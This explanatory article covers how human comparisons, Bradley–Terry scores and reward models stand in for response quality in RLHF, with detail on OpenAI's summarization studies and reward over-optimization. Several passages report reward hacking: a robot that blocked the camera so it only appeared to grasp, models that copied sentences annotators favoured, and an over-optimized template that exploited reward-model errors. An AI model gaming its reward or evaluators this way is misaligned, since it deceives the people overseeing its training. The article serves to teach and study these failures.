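# Why the quality of a language model's response is hard to quantify, and how human rankings stand in for it

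## What is being measured, and how a ranking becomes a number

A large language model is a computer program that writes a response to a prompt, which consists of a person's request and any conversation before it. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to answer questions well. To train it to answer well, developers need a measure of which responses are good, but no formula provides one for most requests.

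The usual substitute for a direct measure of quality is human judgment. Developers pay people, called annotators, to compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. They then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its responses score well with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It assumes that many such choices together capture what the developers wanted to measure, which is harder to define than it looks.

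### One request, many best responses

People who type "explain inflation" may need different answers, and a response that suits one would fail another. A ten-year-old needs a few sentences about why the same pocket money buys fewer sweets. A student with an exam tomorrow needs the definition, the way statisticians measure inflation, and the causes the examiner expects. Someone whose rent has just gone up may want to know when prices will stop rising, and would find a lecture on the money supply rather cold. A physicist may mean the expansion of the universe in its first instant.

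Most requests are like this. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to compare models. GPT-4o marked 76% as open-ended, meaning that many different detailed responses would do, 19% as subjective, and 18% as missing information that any useful response would need. Only 27% asked for a specific, short answer. The figures are rough because the labels overlap and a model assigned them, but they leave little doubt that most of the queries were open-ended.

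The inflation example combines three difficulties. It helps to separate them, because a remedy for one does not solve the others.

The quality of a response has several parts, such as accuracy, completeness, brevity and warmth, and improving one can worsen another. Adding a needed caveat makes the response longer, and a friendly opening delays the answer. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, observed that a measurement describes one attribute of an object, so counting a table's legs does not describe the table. An annotator's single overall verdict doesn't show how they weighed the different parts of quality, and annotators weigh them differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, searched two collections of human judgments for pairs where annotators preferred opposite responses. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes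 a better gift. Annotators split between a 356-word response listing factors to consider and a 53-word response that amounted to "it depends on the person". Differences over length played a part in 38% of the disagreements sampled from one collection and 44% of those from the other.

A prompt also states only part of what its writer wants, and the annotator is usually not the person who wrote it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked annotators to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They acknowledged that an annotator's reading of a prompt could still differ from what the user intended.

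Malaviya and colleagues tested the effect of adding context to each query, in the form of invented follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", for instance, they might add that the person asking has high blood pressure. Agreement among human judges rose by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the models under comparison, though only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Adding context could also change which model people preferred. Without it, they preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When the models wrote new responses using the context and the judges saw it too, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. When only the judges received the context and read the original responses, they still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%. So for the human judges, most of the reversal seems to come from how well each model adapted its response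 to the context.

Other requests have many equally good responses, however much anyone knows about the user. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture from a course on RLHF, compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. One is in tidy rhyming couplets, while the other is looser and jokes about the fish's three-second memory. More context would settle the coffee question for a person with high blood pressure, but it is hard to say what fact would settle which poem is better. Unless the form offers a tie, an annotator still has to pick one, and the data records that choice in the same way as a choice against a response with a factual error.

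These difficulties don't arise when a program can check the answer, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. A single request often combines requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, gives the example of a user who wants a short poem about goldfish in which every sentence begins with g. A few lines of code can check the first letter of each sentence, and can label pairs of responses by that criterion at almost no cost. Lambert also thinks the poem written under this constraint came out better than one written without it, which such code could not have established.

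### Why people choose instead of defining or scoring

A 2017 experiment shows what writing the missing formula by hand involves, in a setting much simpler than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more reward. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the number. OpenAI's public account of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the researchers spent two hours writing such a rule, a short formula that combined the robot's backward rotation with its height and the speed of its joints. The robot did a backflip, but not very gracefully.

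The alternative was to show a person two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and ask which looked more like a backflip. The program fitted a reward to those choices and trained the robot on it, while sending the person new pairs of clips. After about 900 choices, which took under an hour of human time, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers said this flip was also the more elegant one, but they had made the choices themselves, so their comparison was not blind. Their tests on eight standard robot tasks are firmer evidence. Training on 700 human comparisons per task, mostly from contractors who spent three to five seconds on each, worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' true reward.

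Choosing also has an advantage over scoring because it doesn't require a fixed standard. To give a response 7 out of 10, an annotator must decide what a 7 means and apply that meaning consistently to every response. An annotator choosing between two responses can judge each against the other. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, their program also learned better from comparisons, while on Atari video games neither form of feedback was reliably better. Researchers have since compared the two forms of feedback on language models.

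People can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons the approach works. An annotator who could not explain inflation clearly may still recognize a clear explanation.

But a choice carries little information. The winner is only better than the alternatives shown, so comparing two wrong explanations of inflation still produces a winner. People also choose by what they can see. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. A confident paragraph with an invented statistic can mislead evaluators in the same way, but there is no obvious equivalent aid for judging text.

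### From choices to a scale

Psychologists were trying to measure quality long before language models existed. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* considered qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting and of children's drawings. Thurstone started from the observation that people are inconsistent and may choose differently when comparing the same two specimens on different days. This inconsistency can be used to measure how far apart the specimens are in quality. A specimen that wins 99 of 100 comparisons is far ahead of the other, while one that wins 55 is only slightly ahead.

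Thurstone converted winning percentages into distances by assuming that a specimen's impression of quality varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, following a bell curve. The specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment wins. In the simplest version, where all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, the distance between two specimens is 1.41 times the point on the standard bell curve that matches the winning percentage. A specimen that wins 69% of the time corresponds to a point of about 0.5, so it sits about 0.7 units above its rival, where one unit is the typical fluctuation of a single impression. Any specimen can be chosen as the zero of the scale. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but valued the method because its results could at least be checked for internal consistency.

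The formula that developers of language models use came from food research. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts that an interest in taste tests lay behind it, since tasters tire quickly and do better with a few samples at a time. In 1952 Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive number for its "worth", and set the chance that a taster prefers one item to another equal to the first item's worth divided by the sum of the two. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929, and chess players' Elo ratings work in a similar way. If one writes each worth as the exponential of a score r, the Bradley–Terry model takes this form:

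P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose one explanation of inflation has a score of 1.2 and another has a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that people will choose the first explanation about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Doubling the difference to 1.6 gives 83%, and larger differences approach 100% without reaching it. According to Bradley, Thurstone's bell curve gives very similar results in practice.

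The score difference measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much the choice matters to them. If almost everyone prefers the version without a typo, the formula gives two otherwise identical explanations very different scores. The formula also implies that the error rate approaches zero as the score difference grows, but real annotators sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is large, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

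In practice, people supply the choices, and a computer searches for the scores that best account for them. These scores can be very useful because they also predict choices between items that nobody has compared. Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four versions of a product in which no taster compared the third with the fourth. Their fitted scores, 0.23 and 0.14, imply that tasters would choose the third about 62% of the time. A reward model extends the idea to responses that did not exist when the annotators did their work.

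These predictions depend on all the items fitting on a single scale. Bradley found that the model usually fits food tests well, and that when it fails, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack. A refusal to answer ranked alongside three responses that comply seems to be such a case.

People can also rank the same things in different orders. In a small example from 1952, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, making 15 comparisons each. The first judge chose the first diet once and each of the others seven times. The second judge chose the first diet seven times, the second five times and the third three times. The combined totals are 8, 12 and 10, and a statistician who saw only those would find no detectable difference between the diets. Both judges may have had real preferences, but pooling their choices hid the disagreement. Thurstone had already warned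 that the method was safe for a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that annotators will prefer one response to another, it may mean that nobody can tell the two apart, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A single score per response can't distinguish these cases. Reward models also don't reliably predict 50% in such cases. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained by standard methods favored one response about as firmly when annotators had split as when they had agreed.

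### Six comparisons from one ranking

Annotators often put several responses in order instead of judging one pair. If they rank four explanations of inflation from A (best) to D (worst), the order gives six pairwise comparisons, since A beats three others, B beats two and C beats one. In general, n responses give n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

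Suppose that a reward model trained on many such rankings gives these four explanations scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.1 and −1.5. The formula then makes a prediction for every pair:

| Pair | Score difference | People choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 69% |
| A and C | 1.3 | 79% |
| A and D | 2.7 | 94% |
| B and C | 0.5 | 62% |
| B and D | 1.9 | 87% |
| C and D | 1.4 | 80% |

The six comparisons from one ranking of four responses provide less information than six from different people, because they all reflect the same annotator's mood and reading of the prompt. Reward model training has to account for this. A ranking also cannot record circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, even if the annotator would have expressed them when judging the pairs separately.

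Only the middle column of the table comes from the data. Adding 5 to all four scores leaves every difference the same, and therefore every prediction. Annotators never compare an explanation of inflation with a goldfish poem, so their choices do not show how one prompt's scores relate to another's. A score of 1.2 for the explanation and 3 for the poem does not mean the poem is better. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that responses written by their annotators averaged 0. This is a convenience for the later training, much like Thurstone's choice of one specimen as the origin.

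### The loop

With a way to turn choices into scores, developers can train a language model on human judgment in four steps.

1. They take a set of prompts and have the current language model write several responses to each.
2. Annotators rank the responses, or choose between them in pairs.
3. The developers train a reward model on those comparisons. It is typically a language model with its last layer changed, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number.
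4. They adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

Then they return to the first step with the adjusted model and sample again. They repeat the process because a reward model learns only from the kinds of response that annotators saw. As the language model changes, it produces new kinds of response, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the feedback at the start, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over, because its reward captured only part of the goal. The corresponding failure in language models is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people's actual preference for the responses falls.

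Fresh rounds cost money, however. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, as small, and expects a team to discard much of the early data. Developers also do not always collect data evenly across rounds. Most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues used came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

### How to read an agreement rate

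Since there is no answer key, researchers usually report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response. Ouyang and colleagues reported a rate of 72.6% for the annotators who produced their training data, which they described as quite high, and cited 73% among researchers in an earlier project on judging summaries.

The 73% agreement rate should be compared with chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If annotators choose each of two options equally often, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

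Papers also calculate agreement in different ways, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Malaviya and colleagues had three judges for each comparison and counted how many sided with the majority. Three people tossing coins would score 75% on that measure, because at least two of them always match. Allowing ties lowers the chance score to about 63% if people use all three options equally. The 66% to 71% that the human judges reached without context is therefore close to chance, even though it looks similar to the 73% figure.

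One way to convert an agreement rate into an accuracy is to assume that every comparison has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability p, and that annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.73 then gives a p of about 0.84. If these assumptions held, hiring more annotators would reduce the errors, and a majority vote of five would be right about 97% of the time.

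That reasoning assumes there is a right answer. If there isn't one, and 84% of people prefer longer explanations, 16% prefer shorter ones, and everyone chooses according to taste without error, two people picked at random will still agree 73% of the time, by the same arithmetic. A majority vote of five then mostly removes the 16% from the record, because there are no mistakes to correct. A reward model trained on the result will push the language model toward long explanations for everybody.

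Taste and missing context appear to account for a large part of real disagreement. In the two collections that Zhang and colleagues studied, 39% and 24% of the pairs showed diverging preferences. They concluded that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the sampled cases from one collection and 24% from the other. The researchers assigned these causes by reading the examples themselves, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of just under 0.6. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but only a very large correction would make errors the main cause.

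The assumption of independence is just as doubtful, and it leads to the opposite error. If most annotators believe the same confidently stated falsehood, the agreement rate will go up even though they are wrong.

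## Judging summaries: a first attempt that rewarded copying, and its repair

Annotators can share a shortcut as easily as a false belief. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained models to write summaries that annotators would prefer, but the models mostly copied sentences from the text. Much the same team tried again a year later, with larger models and a very different way of working with annotators. Although the models in both studies were tiny by current standards, the studies show how much the results depend on how people judge the summaries.

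Most of the texts were posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often add "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a sentence or two of summary to long posts. The others were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which the news sites published with short highlights. Each text therefore came with a human-written summary, which researchers call the reference summary.

### One choice out of four

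In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Annotators hired through Scale AI read a text and four summaries of it, then picked the best summary. Training each of the main summary models used 60,000 of these choices.

The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Good annotators often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to rescale their ratings before combining them. When many scores clustered around values such as 7 and 8, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted as the model changed and annotators adjusted to its new kinds of output. Asking annotators to pick the best of four summaries avoided these problems, and it yielded more information from each reading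 of a long post than asking them to choose between two.

The Bradley–Terry formula extends to four options. The chance that an annotator picks a given option as the best is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. For the four explanations of inflation, with scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.1 and −1.5, this gives 56%, 25%, 15% and 4%. Picking only the best option provides less information than a full ranking, because it doesn't show how the annotator would order the other three.

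When the authors did the task themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47, roughly the same as 73% agreement on a choice between two. According to the body of the paper, annotators agreed with the authors much less often, 38% of the time when judging how positive a text was and 46% on Reddit summaries, or 0.17 and 0.28 after the correction. An appendix instead reports those two percentages as agreement among annotators, and gives 44% and 38%, respectively, for agreement between annotators and authors. By either set of figures, the annotators' choices were only a weak guide to what the authors would have chosen.

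For simple judgments of style this hardly mattered. In another part of the study, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, and annotators picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons. It also won 77% of the time against a model rewarded by a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative, so the annotators' choices captured something the program had missed.

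### Summaries that annotators liked and researchers did not

Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. They looked at the summaries for an explanation and found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A program that simply returned the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

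Copying did have one real advantage. The authors checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model for statements that the post did not support, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) sets the results beside the share of sentences that did not come from the post:

| Model, on Reddit posts | Sentences not in the post | Accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 6 of 30 |
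| Trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 8 of 30 |
| Trained on annotators' choices | 29% | 26 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 94% | 11 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or combining sentences so that the result was false. Annotators had instructions to mark down anything that didn't appear in the text, but none to mark down copying. The original GPT-2 copied occasionally, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so training on the annotators' choices made copying more frequent.

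Annotators also preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the authors considered accurate and better at capturing the overall message, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the preference for copying. The authors suspected that annotators were following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it", because checking whether a sentence appears in the text is much quicker than working out whether a paraphrase is fair. They inferred this from the results and did not test it by watching annotators work or asking them to explain their choices.

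For news articles, the annotators may have been partly right. In the second study, a new group of annotators again rated the first three sentences above the references. After adjusting for length, the first three sentences still scored slightly higher, 5.68 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The researchers then read 20 of the 143 cases in which annotators strongly preferred the first three sentences. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, probably because its writer assumed that readers had already seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators had judged reasonably and that the references were poor.

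The evaluation was also circular, because the 96% figure came from the same pool of people whose choices had trained the model. It mainly showed that the model had learned to please them. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of test "perilous" for that reason.

### Fresh comparisons against fixed ones

The 2019 study also tested whether annotators need to judge new outputs as the model changes. In the fixed version, annotators chose only among outputs from the original GPT-2. In the fresh version, they kept receiving outputs from the model as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Both versions used 60,000 choices.

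The authors report in the introduction that annotators preferred the model trained on fresh data to the one trained on fixed data 71% of the time on Reddit posts. Their detailed results, however, give 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news. The model trained on fixed data often wrote inaccurate summaries. Fresh data made no visible difference on the style tasks, where preferences split 50% to 50% and 52% to 48%. The authors thought this might be because those tasks needed so little data.

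The advantage on summaries fits the earlier robot and Atari experiments, in which feedback collected only at the start gave poor results. Its size is much less certain, because training the same model twice can give noticeably different results. In the same set of tests, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 choices lost to one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40%. More data is unlikely to have made the model that much worse, so a gap of this size can probably arise by chance.

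Fresh data also had a drawback that may have contributed to the copying. Annotators typically had to return their answers within about 30 minutes to avoid delaying training. By the time Scale AI identified a careless annotator, some of that person's choices could already have been used to train the reward model. The authors decided that in future they would collect a large batch, train on it, and then collect another, as later projects with several rounds also did.

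### Closer work with the annotators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed that plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They started with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters that they had trained to imitate reference summaries, and gathered about 65,000 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. They also put far more effort than before into the people making the comparisons.

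The researchers began by comparing many summaries and discussing where they disagreed, then wrote detailed instructions based on those discussions. New annotators practiced on a shared set of examples, and on some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators who were too slow or agreed too rarely with the researchers did not continue. The others could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed one reason to rush.

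Before annotators saw the original post, they read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. Stiennon and colleagues added this step because it brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story tends to miss. The step also seems particularly well suited to the copying problem, because annotators have to work out what a summary means before they have any text to match it against.

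Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could keep measuring agreement. On the comparisons that researchers had judged most often, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The large gap of 2019 had closed, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that annotators agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

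Agreement depended heavily on the pair, ranging from about 65% for the least skilled annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to spend the money on judging three different pairs. Dropping the choices that annotators were less sure of, or the annotators who agreed least, did not improve the reward model, so even doubtful choices contained some information.

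After discussing a comparison, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their original disagreement must therefore have been over things that discussion can settle, such as a missed detail or how much an omission matters, though people also give way to each other in discussion. The researchers defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the 77% figure measures how well annotators had learned to apply those judgments. Stiennon and colleagues thought this acceptable for summaries, but not for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they argued, the people affected by the model should help define good behavior.

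### What counted as a good summary

The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. The instructions broke this down into six criteria, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching the post's style. Annotators had no formula for weighing these against each other and were expected to learn to do this through practice and feedback.

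For evaluation, annotators also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes:

- Coverage: how much of the important information from the post the summary includes.
- Accuracy: whether the post supports what the summary states. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the score to 5.
- Coherence: how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality: how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

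Ratings on separate axes can record that one summary covers more and another is more accurate. In one difficult comparison, a woman had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14, and about trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party, but it included doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the post, mentioning only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

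Across the models, overall quality was closely correlated with coverage. Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for summaries from a model of the same size trained to imitate them.

### Counting shared words

Before this work, researchers usually scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed a family of measures that count the words, word pairs or longer sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. The simplest is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the new summary.

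Suppose the reference is "My landlord will not fix the fridge". The nonsensical "My fridge will not fix the landlord" contains all seven words and scores 100%. "The owner of the flat refuses to repair the refrigerator" shares only the word "the" and scores 14%. Counting pairs of neighboring words lowers the nonsensical sentence's score to 50%, but it also lowers the paraphrase's score to zero. Because this version of the score measures only how much of the reference appears in the summary, it also doesn't penalize a summary for being too long.

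Stiennon and colleagues tested how often ROUGE picked the same summary as an annotator. In each pair, both summaries came from the same model, so the measures could not succeed merely by recognizing the better model. The table compares ROUGE with the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and with two very simple rules:

| How often each agreed with an annotator | Model trained by imitation | Model trained on comparisons |
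|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model | 70% | 62% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 57% | 56% |
| Choosing the one that copies more | 56% | 53% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

The reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator could. ROUGE did no better than picking the longer summary, and no better than chance on summaries from the better model. The scores in the second column are lower for nearly every method, probably because two summaries from a good model tend to be closer in quality.

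A measure can also fail when developers use it as a target. To test this, the researchers had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. When they scored with ROUGE, human approval peaked with fewer summaries to choose from, and at a much lower level, than when they scored with a reward model. In the 2019 study, the model that imitated reference summaries of news articles scored higher on ROUGE than the one trained on annotators' choices (31.1 to 28.7), but annotators preferred the second model 80% of the time. The second model mostly copied, so this result suggests that ROUGE and the annotators measured different things more than it suggests that the annotators were right.

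Word overlap has not become more useful since. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that on most collections of text, ROUGE scores correlate weakly or even negatively with human judgments of summaries by newer language models. Patents are an exception, because a good summary of a patent has to keep its exact terms. Researchers now often use language models to judge summaries too, but *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that these models favor their own summaries, especially those that share few words with the human-written summary.

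### How much better the summaries became

The main test of the 2020 models was how often annotators preferred their summaries to the references. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size trained only to imitate references won 43%. A larger model also trained on comparisons won about 70%.

Some of the improvement was due to length. Annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries close to the limit of 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers fitted a formula that predicted annotators' choices from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. The larger model's win rate fell from 70% to 65%, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the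 same size. Voters on public chatbot rankings later showed the same preference for long responses.

The reward model also favored longer summaries, more strongly than the annotators did. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other annotators preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model was very sensitive to some other changes. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did the neglecting or the apologizing, it scored the original higher in 97% of cases.

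The copying had largely gone. The larger model's summaries had a 46% overlap of word pairs with the post, slightly less than the imitation model's 49%. Annotators now gave low ratings to the copied opening sentences of a Reddit post, which had beaten everything else in 2019. We can't tell how much of the change came from the chat room and the careful instructions, because the researchers had also enlarged the models, started them from imitation and filtered the posts, and they never ran the new models with the old annotators. The drop in ratings for the copied opening sentences is the best evidence that the judging itself had changed, since no model wrote those sentences.

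The study also did not settle whether comparisons are a better use of money than good examples. The reference summaries were whatever Reddit users had written, so a model trained to imitate them learned from the bad ones too. A fairer test would have trained a model on summaries that the same annotators wrote carefully, in as many hours as they spent comparing, but the researchers considered that too expensive.

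### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Both studies relied on a further safeguard. A reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, so the researchers penalized the language model for moving too far from where it began. During training, the model received this adjusted score for each summary:

adjusted score = reward model's score − β × log(P_now / P_start)

P_now is the probability that the model in training would write that exact summary, and P_start is the probability that the starting model would. If the model has become 20 times as likely to write it, the natural logarithm of P_now/P_start is about 3. With β at 0.05, the value in the final 2020 models, the penalty is about 0.15. The average of this logarithm over everything the trained model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The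 KL penalty is named after it.

β decides how much the reward model's opinion counts. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of training, in which each summary's starting probability is multiplied by exp(score / β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With β at 0.05, a summary that scores 0.1 higher than another gains on it by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. With β at 0.5, the factor is only 1.2. A summary that the starting model would almost never write needs an enormous score to become common.

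Without the penalty, the text becomes incoherent. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it while training GPT-2 to write positive continuations, the model continued a sentence about love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A program that scores positive language may well rate that highly. With the penalty, the model has to produce positive continuations that the starting model might plausibly have written.

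The penalty keeps text fluent, but it can't make up for a bad reward. The team found this out by accident when a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it was now trained to produce text that people would rate lowest. The instructions had told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

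### When a higher score means a worse summary

Varying β also let Stiennon and colleagues measure over-optimization directly. They trained several models against a single earlier reward model of theirs, with penalties ranging from strong to weak. Annotators compared each model's summaries with the references, and the researchers checked the results against the reward model's predictions.

With a strong penalty, the model stayed close to its starting point, and its summaries improved roughly as predicted. As the penalty weakened, the predicted win rate kept rising while the real one leveled off and then fell. Eventually, the higher the reward model scored a summary, the less likely people were to prefer it.

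Any reward model's score reflects partly quality and partly error, and training rewards the language model equally for both. At first, the language model can raise its score by improving its summaries, for example by including the main point. Once it has made most of these improvements, exploiting the reward model's errors becomes easier than improving the summaries further. The text that exploits them looks less and less like anything annotators have judged, so the errors get larger. According to OpenAI's account, the best summaries had about the same predicted score as the top 1% of the references. The reward model's training data contained very few examples of human writing above that level.

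At the far end of the curve, the model had apparently found a template that scored well on almost any post. A 28-year-old man had asked Reddit whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The heavily optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea for help. In the summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unemployed man's job search, someone also "stubbornly postponees" something, and both summaries include a row of question marks and a plea to change this behavior. The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about.

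This model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 250, compared with 14 for the larger of the two final models. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 14 means the trained model is on average about 1.3 times as likely as the starting model to choose each token it writes, while a divergence of 250 means it is about 180 times as likely.

Tracing such curves precisely takes a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the annotators, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They could then see how the gold score changed as a language model optimized against an imitation. For reinforcement learning, if d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score follows this formula closely:

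change in quality = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and on how many comparisons it learned from. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone by d = exp(a/b). The second distance is about 2.7 times the first, whatever the constants are. In terms of KL divergence, a model is back to its starting quality when it has gone about 7.4 times as far as it had at the peak. These results concern one program's agreement with another, but the shape matches what Stiennon and colleagues found with people.

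Later researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports that correcting for length did not remove this pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but that each further round brings a smaller gain.

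There is also no single safe distance from the starting model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that replaced the KL penalty with a different term. Models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family was already badly over-optimized at similar distances. The reward model's score does not show when responses start to get worse, so developers have to find that point by asking people to judge the new responses.

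## Ranking answers to other people's requests: InstructGPT and ChatGPT's reviewers

A person judging a summary can check it against the original post, but most requests to a language model come with nothing to check the response against. When somebody types "Name some rare gems", the annotator comparing the responses doesn't know whether that person is writing a quiz, shopping for a ring or just trying out the software. The annotator has to guess what the person wanted before deciding which response provides it, and usually doesn't find out whether the guess was right.

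OpenAI first used this kind of judgment in a product with InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model. Ouyang and colleagues described the work in 2022. Far stronger models have since replaced InstructGPT, but people still do much the same job for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as leaked documents showed in September 2026.

### Requests from strangers

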